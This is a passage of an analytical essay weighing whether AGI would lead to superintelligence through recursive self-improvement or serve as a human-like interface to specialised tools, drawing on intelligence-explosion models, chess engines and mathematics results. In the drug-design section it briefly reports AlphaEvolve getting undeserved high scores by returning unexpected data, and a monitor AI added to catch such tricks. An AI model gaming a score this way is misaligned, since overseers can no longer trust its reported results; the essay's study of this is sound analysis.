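The third row technically describes an intelligence explosion, but a mild one, since the pace takes seven and a half years to double. The first row still leads to software a thousand times better within 17 years. When λ is less than β, progress slows but never stops, unlike in Chalmers's example of gains that halve each time. So an AGI could lead to superintelligence without any explosion. Whether there is an explosion affects how fast AGI would lead to superintelligence, and only partly whether AGI is sufficient for it.

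A thousandfold improvement in software could mean a thousand times as many automated researchers of the same quality, or a smaller number of better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these effects. It defines efficiency as the amount of AI research that a unit of computing power produces on automated tasks, and capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Greater efficiency has the same effect as adding more automated researchers, while greater capability lets them take over tasks that only people could do before. The simple model assumes that every task is automated from the start, so it describes only what happens once AI can do all of them.

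### Whether research gets harder too fast

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument underestimates diminishing returns. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* addresses the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will accelerate through recursive self-improvement, bringing about a break in human history. This acceleration requires returns to stay high for a long time, and the record of other technologies suggests they don't. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied fields including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, and found that a steady rate of progress requires more and more researchers as the easier discoveries run out.

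This is strong evidence that β is greater than zero, but not that it is greater than λ, which is what would stop an explosion. Better drugs and wheat varieties don't produce more researchers, so the number of researchers in those fields grew only because societies paid for more people. Fully automated AI research would be unusual because its product is more researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that it took seven decades for the number of researchers in the United States to grow 100-fold, while an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years through efficiency gains at the current pace.

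The outcome then depends on the ratio λ/β, which researchers call the returns to research effort, or r. Eth and Davidson (2025) use a similar ratio in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The best available figures come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), whom Chan and colleagues cite. Using historical data on three areas of AI research, they got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. However, the 90% ranges are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 in one area, 0.38 to 2.71 in another, and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

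Using the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. They start from an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, progress becomes ten times faster after about eight and a half doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months.

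The arithmetic is correct, but the data behind it have a problem. In the period Ho and Whitfill studied, companies were rapidly buying more chips as well as hiring more researchers. Some of the progress credited to the researchers probably came from the chips or depended on them. That would make r look higher than it would be with a fixed number of chips, which is the case being modeled. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the number of researchers is hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill estimated it by counting the people who had published papers in an area.

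Other errors bias estimates of r downward. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools. They also count a more capable AI simply as more researchers, when one very good researcher may be worth more than any number of average ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, reviews an earlier estimate by Erdil and colleagues and calls the evidence inconclusive. It still recommends preparing for an explosion, which seems reasonable when the central estimates are above 1 and nobody can rule out either answer.

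At some point r has to fall below 1. With the averaged estimates, the model predicts that software would become infinitely good about 19 months after the start, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect an S-shaped curve, with growth that accelerates and then flattens out, and say that nobody knows where the flattening would begin. The route view only requires it to begin some way above human level.

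### Experiments, chips and slow steps

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its products. If a company gained a million researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

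In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how companies shift spending between researchers and computing power when relative prices change, to see whether one can replace the other. Their findings were inconclusive. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms don't help in this case because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

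Defenders of the argument reply that researchers already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and that better researchers would predict them more accurately. This is plausible, but some improvements make little difference at small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power, so an AI that ran only small experiments could have overlooked it.

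Even an AI that found every improvement of this kind would gain little from them without bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's capabilities only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training. With a fixed number of chips, an AI could keep finding better algorithms indefinitely, but the systems it trained would stop improving once they reached that limit.

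Tasks that AI can't do are another obstacle. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each of which uses half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI very quickly improves the parts it's good at, and progress then slows down until it can improve the rest. Some parts are also close to their natural limits. For example, a program that uses its chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

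Some steps also take time regardless of how many researchers there are. A major training run can take three months or more, and a faster researcher still has to wait for it to finish. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how the interval between rounds of research affects the course of an intelligence explosion. Developers can partly avoid the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much improvement that would allow.

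None of these obstacles has to be permanent, because companies can buy more chips. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and AI can help design the chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models loops like these. According to Chan and colleagues, it finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle trigger an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. But factories and power stations take years to build. A shortage of chips is therefore a good reason to doubt that the step to superintelligence would take only months, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would happen at all.

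### Whether the gains would spread

An AI could become superhuman at AI research without becoming superhuman at much else. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, meaning that the self-improving ability might have little to do with the abilities people care about. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so they can improve at an accelerating rate while broad capabilities lag far behind.

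Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, and they expect it in software, mathematics and games. There is good reason to expect this, because an AI working to make a program run faster can test a change within minutes and get a clear result. Developers can use such results to train it further without any human examples. It takes much longer to find out whether a drug is safe, and there may never be a clear answer as to whether an essay is wise.

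A narrow acceleration could still turn into a broad one. An AI working only to improve benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a system keep learning after its release. Developers could then use that algorithm for biology or law. This is Chalmers's indirect correlation, in which a good programmer builds a good biologist. It's quite plausible, since human programmers who know little biology have built systems that predict protein structures better than biologists can. But they needed biological data, and a faster programmer can't produce data that nobody has collected.

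Whether the gains spread may matter more than the value of r in choosing between the two views. If they do, a single process produces an AI that is superhuman at nearly everything, as the route view expects. Otherwise, the result is close to the core of the module view.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

AI already does some of the work of developing AI. Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year.

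These are a company's figures about its own product, and the share of work AI does isn't the same as the increase in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The rapid growth in AI's share matters more than its level, because most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. At 90%, the work would go ten times as fast.

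Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems have outperformed human experts at solving one AI safety research problem and, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. They cite an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Trehan and Chopra (2026), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that AI research agents had weaknesses both in choosing research ideas and in carrying them out.

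AI is strongest on problems that are already defined and have answers that can be checked quickly. Open-ended research also involves deciding which problem to work on, and there is little evidence that AI can do this well. Anthropic compared Claude with its researchers on decisions about what to do next. Its model Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. That is a real improvement, but choosing a good next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project.

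Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more human researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In recent years, AI companies' research effort and the efficiency of their algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. For the loop to sustain itself, each tripling of efficiency would therefore have to produce AI good enough to triple the research effort.

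Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For those seven points to triple the research effort, each has to raise it by about 15%, because seven increases of 15% multiply to nearly three. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain per point appears to be lower than 15%. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. At the start of that period there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers, and by the end Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, which would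 put the true figure below 9%.

This is the most direct test of the argument so far, and it suggests that AI progress wasn't accelerating by itself in mid-2026. The test is rough, because it relies on staff surveys and on a model in which a point on the index always has the same effect, though the effect is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

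Chan and colleagues reach a more urgent conclusion. Chan's coauthors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but say that newer systems are probably approaching it and that governments should prepare now. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. They add that if recent trends continue, by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects that last months, though they call such extrapolations tentative.

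### What experts expect

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the median AI researcher surveyed by Grace and colleagues (2024) gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The survey predates the 2026 evidence, and it doesn't show what respondents would say about a step to superintelligence that took twenty years.

In a smaller study in August 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked whether growth in effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would become three times faster by 2029. The median AI expert gave this a 20% chance. Superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting events, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

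These forecasts are compatible. An AI could build its successor without help but no faster than people would have, if it had to wait for the same training runs on the same chips. Clark works for a company that is trying to build such a system, so he has better information than most people and more reason to expect success.

### What "automatically" would require

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would certainly follow once a sufficiently intelligent machine existed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) replies that the feedback loop could fail at either step. Better AI might not be better at the particular tasks that hold research back, and more research might not produce better AI. Even when both steps work, feedback alone doesn't determine how fast something grows, as the four rows of the table illustrate.

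AGI is sufficient only if it is good at AI research, including the parts that are hard to check, and the gains spread. It also has to be cheap enough to run in large numbers, with enough chips left over for its experiments. If "automatically" also means quickly, and companies can't get many more chips in that time, λ has to exceed β for long enough to take AI well past human level.

A few of these conditions seem likely to hold eventually. A company with an AGI could train it further in AI research, as universities train people. Running costs have been falling for years, and the supply of chips is growing. The condition least likely to hold is probably that advances in AI research would spread to everything else, because that depends on data and experiments in the outside world that programming cannot replace.

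Even if all the conditions hold, an intelligence explosion would still depend on people allowing it. Companies own the chips and decide how many go to AI researchers, and governments can restrict what the companies do. Chalmers thinks decisions like these are the most likely reason an explosion would not occur. People might choose not to build the next system or might stop others from building it, and the AIs themselves might not want successors. Local opposition is already a factor. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026 after nearby residents objected.

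## The argument that human-complete AI would be an interface

The module view treats human-complete AI as the interface to a separate core that produces the superhuman results. The argument for it needs four premises:

1. Much of what makes an AI human-complete is specific to humans. Examples are holding a conversation, having good manners and reading people's intentions.
2. Superhuman capability in science, design or search doesn't depend on these skills.
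3. Engineers can build that capability, and go on improving it, separately from the human-like part.
4. The human-like part then gives people access to the capability and adds none of its own.

If the second and third premises are true, a superhuman core could exist before any AI matched people at everything. The first and second count against the claim that one faculty produces both human-level and superhuman results. But someone could accept all three and still expect an AGI to build a superintelligence. Only the fourth premise rules that out, and fewer people defend it than any of the others.

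### Where the premises come from

The second and third premises draw most heavily on Drexler, who starts from the fact that companies produce AI through research and development, which consists of many separate tasks. He argues in three steps that this process could speed itself up. Advances in AI will let people automate, or at least speed up, every human task. The AI research that people still do consists of human tasks. So advances in AI will speed up all AI research. None of these steps requires a single system that can do everything. One program could search for better network designs while another looked for better training settings, and engineers would use the results to build the next set of tools.

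Drexler also treats developing an AI and using it as separate jobs. A translation program doesn't need to contain an AI developer, so a company can spend enormous resources building it, then test and release a fixed version. He expects superhuman translation to draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and other subjects. His services have narrow jobs but may know a great deal, including about people. This makes his version of the second premise weaker than the example of a chess engine would suggest.

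Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* applies the idea to current machine learning. Researchers once worked out by hand the formulas for adjusting a neural network during training. Software such as Theano automated this, which let many more people build networks. Drexler argues that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool", because coordinating the tools is just another task. He also describes language models as "powerful general interfaces", which is close to the language of the module view. But he says the same models also write code and help train other models, so his interface does part of the core's work. In 2019 he pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but he has since acknowledged that a single general technology can provide many of them.

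Goldfeder and colleagues give the most direct case for building specialists. Computing power is limited, and a system that uses all of it on one task should do better at that task than a system that divides it among many. Learning several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", in which training on one task makes a network worse at another because the two need different changes to the same connections. They would rather build the best specialists they can and combine them into larger systems where necessary. Their view that human intelligence is itself specialised resembles the first premise, but they apply it to scientific ability as well as to conversation and manners.

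The idea of a human-like front end comes from Stephen Wolfram, whose company runs the question-answering system Wolfram|Alpha. In *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*, Wolfram (2023) showed ChatGPT making mistakes about the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, the value of 3 to the power 73 and the largest countries in Central America. He thought ChatGPT did well at the "human-like parts" of a task, where there is no precise right answer, and proposed that it pass the rest to Wolfram|Alpha, which turns a question into exact code and computes the answer. Because Wolfram|Alpha accepts questions in English, ChatGPT could use it as a person would.

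Users could try this within months. *ChatGPT Gets Its Wolfram Superpowers* (2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT queried Wolfram|Alpha for figures on beef production, then passed them to Wolfram Language, a programming language, for further processing. The mistakes that prompted the idea date from early 2023 and are weak evidence about current models, but the division of labour is still a clear example of a core and an interface.

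In his 2023 blog post *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests that GPT models, which learn mainly by predicting how a text continues, can add intelligence to their users without having goals of their own. The user could be a person or another AI. He compares the models to a forklift. Barak is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds, but he and a forklift together would be stronger than she is.

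This resembles the fourth premise, because the driver adds none of the lifting power. But Barak separates intelligence from agency, the ability to act on goals, whereas the module view separates scientific ability from the ability to deal with people. His forklift stands for a general model that learned from human writing and has some of both abilities. The gap between intelligence and agency may have narrowed since 2023, as developers have put more effort into training models to carry out long tasks by themselves.

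In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025) of Microsoft AI proposes specialised superintelligence as a goal for his company. He wants systems that solve particular problems, mostly within one domain such as medicine, instead of one system with no limits. His main reason is safety, because he expects these systems to be easier to control. He concedes that developers of less safe systems might move faster, so he isn't predicting that specialised systems will come first. He also wants everyone to have an AI companion, which would need many of the human skills in the first premise. But he presents the companion as a separate product, not as the way people would consult the medical system.

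| Premise | Closest support | How it differs from the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Much of human-completeness is specific to humans | Goldfeder and colleagues | They think all human intelligence is specialised, not just social skill |
| 2. Superhuman capability doesn't depend on it | Drexler; Goldfeder and colleagues | Drexler's services may still need broad knowledge, including knowledge of people |
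| 3. Engineers can build the two separately | Drexler; Goldfeder and colleagues; Suleyman | Suleyman recommends it mainly because it would be safer |
| 4. The human-like part adds only access | Wolfram; Barak | Wolfram's front end also does useful work itself, and Barak's driver supplies goals, not conversation |

### A chess engine beside a model of chess players

Chess already has something like a core and an interface, and researchers have measured how different they are. The core is Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, which searches millions of possible continuations for the move most likely to win. The interface is Maia, a neural network trained to predict what a human player will do, including the mistakes.

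*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a chess program that learned to play like the people whose games it was trained on. Maia is based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, but it was trained on human games from the website Lichess instead. Each of its nine versions was trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength. The same number of self-play games would take Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, from random moves to superhuman strength.

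The researchers then gave each program positions from other human games and counted how often it chose the move the person had made. Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of the moves, Leela matched at most 46%, and Maia matched 46% to 52.9%. Maia's lowest result came from using the version for players rated 1900 to predict the moves of players rated 1100 (the average rating on Lichess is about 1500).

Weakening a strong chess engine doesn't make it play more like a human. Chess websites weaken Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it can look, but the versions that looked furthest ahead were generally the best at predicting people's moves, even those of much weaker players. Among the strongest versions, extra strength made almost no difference to the predictions. Maia's predictions were 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate when it didn't look ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that the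 way Stockfish improves is largely unrelated to the way humans improve. This is what we would expect if the third premise were true, at least for one game.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate versions with a single network that takes both players' ratings into account. The original versions sometimes predicted that players at one level would find the right move, players slightly above them would miss it, and players above those would find it again. The predicted chance of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 1% of positions for the original Maia and 27% for Maia-2. The table shows how often Maia-2 and the strongest versions of the two engines in the test matched human moves. Tang and colleagues used different games from the 2020 study, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

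| Players | Stockfish | Leela | Maia-2 | Maia-2's lead over Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 36.9% | 40.0% | 51.7% | about 12 points |
| Advanced | 39.8% | 44.3% | 54.2% | about 10 points |
| Master | 44.6% | 47.8% | 53.9% | about 6 points |
| Average | 40.4% | 44.0% | 53.3% | about 9 points |

A chess coach could use both kinds of program. Suppose a club player can either sacrifice a knight or exchange queens. According to the engine, the sacrifice gives her a 90% chance of winning if she follows it up correctly and 30% if she doesn't. The exchange gives her 75% if she follows it up correctly and 60% if she doesn't. A model of human players predicts that she will find the right follow-up 20% of the time after the sacrifice and 80% of the time after the exchange. Her real chances are therefore

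$$\text{Sacrifice: } 0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 42\%$$

$$\text{Exchange: } 0.8 \times 75\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 72\%$$

The engine alone would recommend the sacrifice, but combined with the human model it would recommend the exchange. The human model contributes no good moves that the engine missed, and making it more accurate wouldn't strengthen the engine. But adding it makes the player 30 percentage points more likely to win, so giving someone "access" to a capability can help them a great deal.

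*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) reports a similar effect in experiments with chess variants played in teams. In one such variant, hand and brain, one partner names a type of piece and the other decides where to move it, so a good plan can fail if the partner can't follow it. Standard engines were poor teammates for weaker engines. The researchers trained agents that took their partner's weakness into account, and these outperformed engines based on AlphaZero in the team games, despite being worse at ordinary chess. The partners were programs, so the experiments don't show how well the agents would work with people, but they do show that playing well with a weaker partner is a measurably different skill from playing well alone.

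### How much of the human part is specific to humans

Maia supports the first premise, since playing chess well and predicting people's moves are different skills, but its results also show that the skills overlap. A typical chess position allows about 30 moves, so random guesses would match a human's move about 3% of the time. Leela, which learned without any human games, matches 44% on average. Predicting a person's move therefore depends mostly on knowing what good chess looks like, and learning about people adds about nine percentage points. Some of the overlap is trivial, because anyone would recapture a queen. The gain from learning about people also shrinks as the players improve, from about 12 points to about 6, presumably because strong players make fewer characteristically human mistakes.

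Dealing with people probably also takes a mixture of knowledge specific to humans and general reasoning. Knowing that you should accept a business card with both hands in Japan is useful only with humans. But if a client asks a designer to "make it look more professional", the designer has to infer the goal from very little evidence, think of several interpretations and choose the one that best fits what the client said earlier. A scientist trying to explain an odd measurement does much the same. An AI that became better at this kind of inference might well become better at both tasks.

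Another problem is that human-complete AI includes chemistry and bridge design as well as conversation. The first premise is only that *much* of this is specific to humans, and it would be false if *much* were changed to *all*. A defender of the module view could reply that the interface needn't be human-complete, because it only has to converse well and understand what people want. That seems right, and such a system would be easier to keep separate from the core. But the argument would then be about a good conversational system, and it would no longer show what happens when an AI can do everything a human can.

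### Proteins and games

AlphaFold is probably the best evidence for the second premise. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute its success to training and design choices DeepMind made specifically for this task. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or reason about manners or intentions. Stockfish can't either, and its developers have kept making it stronger without adding any language ability.

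These systems also support the third premise, but people had already specified their tasks completely. The rules of chess define winning. For AlphaFold, biologists had spent decades determining protein structures by experiment, and those structures gave DeepMind training data and a way to check its predictions. Scientists also chose the problem, and they decide what to do with the answers. A core that far exceeded people across science would have to do some of this work itself or rely on people or an interface to do it.

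A large enough collection of specialists might cover most of science. In Drexler's account, some services would coordinate the others, so no component would have to be good at everything. This is plausible, but the coordinator would need to understand what the specialists can do and recognize when their answers conflict. The broader the collection, the more the coordinator's job resembles a general scientist's.

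Microsoft's medical system shows how hard it can be to find a purely specialised system outside games and proteins. Suleyman reports that MAI-DxO reached 85% on difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where human doctors reach about 20% at most, though Microsoft didn't let the doctors in the comparison consult colleagues or reference works, which real doctors would do. He presents this as progress towards a domain-specific superintelligence. But MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", a program that directs general-purpose language models to act as a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses and order tests. The panel is specialised, but its medical knowledge comes from the general-purpose models.

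### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics looked like another subject in which specialized systems would lead. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two systems on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best secondary-school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

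A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, which was enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. Google's model was somewhat specialised, since it had been given extra training in mathematics and some general hints about Olympiad problems. AlphaProof had also relied on some general technology, since it was built around a language model. Even so, the broader systems had overtaken the narrower ones.

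Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs a math test called FrontierMath. Its hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose flagship, scored 97.6%, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

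The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that its update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Errors in the test may therefore have caused some of the early failures, but they can't account for most of a jump from 5% to nearly 100%.

Northeastern University's *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity's AI Future* reports that Wolfram didn't expect language models' reasoning abilities to increase exponentially, and thought their contribution was to make "rich linguistic interfaces" possible. In mathematics, however, the models that provide these interfaces have also turned out to be the ones that solve the hardest problems, which is awkward for the view that a language model is only a front end.

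The effect on the second premise depends on what "these skills" include. The general models reached gold level without being human-complete. GPT-5, released the month after the 2025 Olympiad, still lacked long-term memory. So superhuman results don't seem to require an AI that matches people at everything. But the models' command of language, which conversation depends on, does seem to have helped with the mathematics. The strong version of the premise, that a scientific core needs nothing from the human-like part, holds for chess and proteins but looks doubtful for mathematics.

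The third premise has not been refuted as a claim about what is possible, because nobody has shown that a specialised mathematics system with the same resources would do worse than GPT-6 Astra. Companies have probably used far more computing power on general models than on any specialised theorem prover, so the comparison was not fair. But the module view is usually also a prediction about how AI will develop, which depends partly on which kind of system companies choose to fund.

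### Why breadth may have helped

One likely reason is transfer, where learning one thing makes it easier to learn another. A model that learns to program gets practice at breaking a problem into parts, keeping track of conditions and finding its own mistakes, which also helps with proofs. Mathematicians also borrow ideas from distant subjects, and a system that had learned only number theory might never use an idea from physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure. So their disagreement with defenders of general models is partly an empirical one about how much structure different tasks share. Chess shares little with most other work, which may be why breadth has helped less there.

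Breadth also lets developers spread the cost of training. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a general model and another $10 million to adapt it to each field, while a specialist of the same quality costs $100 million to build from scratch. For a company that cares about only one field, the specialist costs about a tenth as much. For 50 fields, the general model costs $1.5 billion in total and the specialists cost $5 billion. At these invented prices, the general model is cheaper from the twelfth field onwards. It can also earn money as a chatbot to pay for the next training run, while a specialist in algebraic geometry has far fewer customers.

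Language may be the most important reason. A chess engine represents a position as an arrangement of pieces, which is useful only for chess. Words can express almost any idea, so a model that reasons in words can restate a problem, try a simpler case, notice that its approach has failed and look for another. It can also learn from textbooks and papers, most of which nobody has translated into a formal language such as Lean. The skill that lets it understand a customer's badly worded request probably also helps it understand a mathematician's unclear description of a problem.

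Goldfeder and colleagues point out that many general models are specialised on the inside, sending each query through only some of their parts to save computing power and reduce interference between tasks. They regard this design as an admission that uniform generality doesn't work. They have a point, and it means that the line between one general system and a team of specialists isn't sharp. But the module view requires the ability to deal with people to be separate from scientific ability. The parts of a general model learn together from the same data, and there's no reason to expect them to divide the work that way, so an engineer couldn't simply remove the conversational part and keep the scientific ability.

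### Where specialists still lead

General models probably still trail specialists on tasks that depend on fast, repetitive search or on data that people don't express in words. Stockfish can examine millions of positions in the time a language model takes to describe a handful, and it runs on an ordinary laptop. AlphaFold works directly with amino-acid sequences and the spatial relationships between atoms, which written descriptions capture badly. Even if a general model learned to predict protein structures equally well, a laboratory with a million proteins to check would still want the specialist because it is smaller and cheaper to run.

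Once a specialist system exists, there is also less incentive to compete with it, because a general model can use it. Wolfram's company now sells its software for this purpose. *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* describes several ways for language models to call on exact computation, including a ready-made "universal agent" that combines a language model with the company's software. The company has a commercial interest in this approach, but general models do routinely use search engines, calculators and programs they write themselves.

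The division of labour in these combinations varies by subject. If somebody asks a chatbot for the best move in a chess position and it gets the answer from Stockfish, the chatbot is an interface in exactly the sense of the module view. In Wolfram's 2023 examples, too, ChatGPT handled the conversation and Wolfram|Alpha did the hard part. In mathematics the roles have nearly reversed. When a language model produces a proof and runs a short program to check some arithmetic, the model both talks to people and has the exceptional ability, while the specialised software does the routine work.

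## Whether the human-like part could remain only an interface

The fourth premise of the module view is that the human-like part gives people access to a superhuman core and adds no capability of its own. One way to test this is to imagine replacing that part with a translator who passes on every request and answer accurately but has no ideas about how to solve the problem. The human-like part was only an interface if the results are just as good, and was doing some of the core's work if they get worse.

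### Designing a drug step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a better gout drug for patients with weak kidneys, because several standard ones are risky for them. The core is a collection of specialised systems that predict protein shapes, search through millions of molecules and estimate side effects, each doing its job far better than any person.

Somebody first has to decide what "better" means for a gout drug. The hospital might want fewer attacks, fewer side effects or a pill that patients will remember to take, and the best drug by one standard may be poor by another. If the doctors knew exactly how to weigh these goals, an interface could pass on the weights. But people often don't know what they want until they see some results. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, found this even in mathematics, where goals are unusually precise. They studied 11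 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs. The mathematicians usually began with a clear objective but discovered many of the details by experimenting, which Bäuerle and colleagues call "intentmaking".

A hospital would need the same back-and-forth, and whoever conducts it has to understand doctors and patients. This fits the module view, because the exchange determines which drug the core looks for but doesn't make the core better at finding drugs.

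The next step is to split the problem up. For a familiar disease, the standard sequence is to choose a protein for the drug to act on, find molecules that bind to it, discard the toxic ones and test the rest. A translator could follow this sequence by rote. If no known protein is suitable, somebody has to think of a different approach, which takes scientific judgement.

Even with a well-understood problem, the wording of the request can affect how well the core solves it. One classic problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. DeepMind's experts found that AlphaEvolve did better when they asked it to improve both a time-limited search and its starting points than when they asked directly for an arrangement of spheres. An interface that translated the original question perfectly would have got a worse answer.

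Picking tools is partly mechanical. Someone could run several toxicity predictors on 500 drugs with known side effects and choose the most accurate. But if those side effects were all observed in people with healthy kidneys, somebody has to realise that the test is weak evidence of how accurate the predictor will be for patients whose bodies clear drugs slowly.

Combining the results is also easy until they conflict. A formula can combine a drug's strength with its price if someone supplies the weights. But if one program predicts that a molecule is safe and another predicts liver damage, averaging the two makes little sense, because one of them is probably wrong and somebody has to work out which.

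The core can also score well without achieving what was intended. Bäuerle and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes produced programs that got undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. A drug search could likewise select a molecule only because the toxicity predictor wrongly rates it as safe. DeepMind's team added a second AI that looks for known tricks, but catching a new one requires understanding what the score was meant to measure.

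Explaining the result comes closest to pure translation, but it still requires knowing what people care about. There may be a thousand facts about the new molecule, and a good explanation picks out the five that would matter to a patient. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern passes on AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that an AI's summary may omit the drawback that matters most to people.

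Translation is enough for the human-like part when someone has already done the thinking by writing the recipe, supplying the weights or designing a score that can't be tricked. A defender of the module view can assign the rest of the thinking to the core so that the human-like part remains an interface, but the core then becomes a general scientist instead of a collection of specialists.

### A human-level AI with superhuman tools

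Now suppose the interface does this thinking about as well as a good human scientist. A biochemist with AlphaFold isn't a superintelligence, and an AI no better than she is will get no more out of each AlphaFold prediction. That is a reason not to call the whole system a superintelligence, although the name seems natural for a system that can use superhuman tools intelligently, even without any one part being superintelligent.

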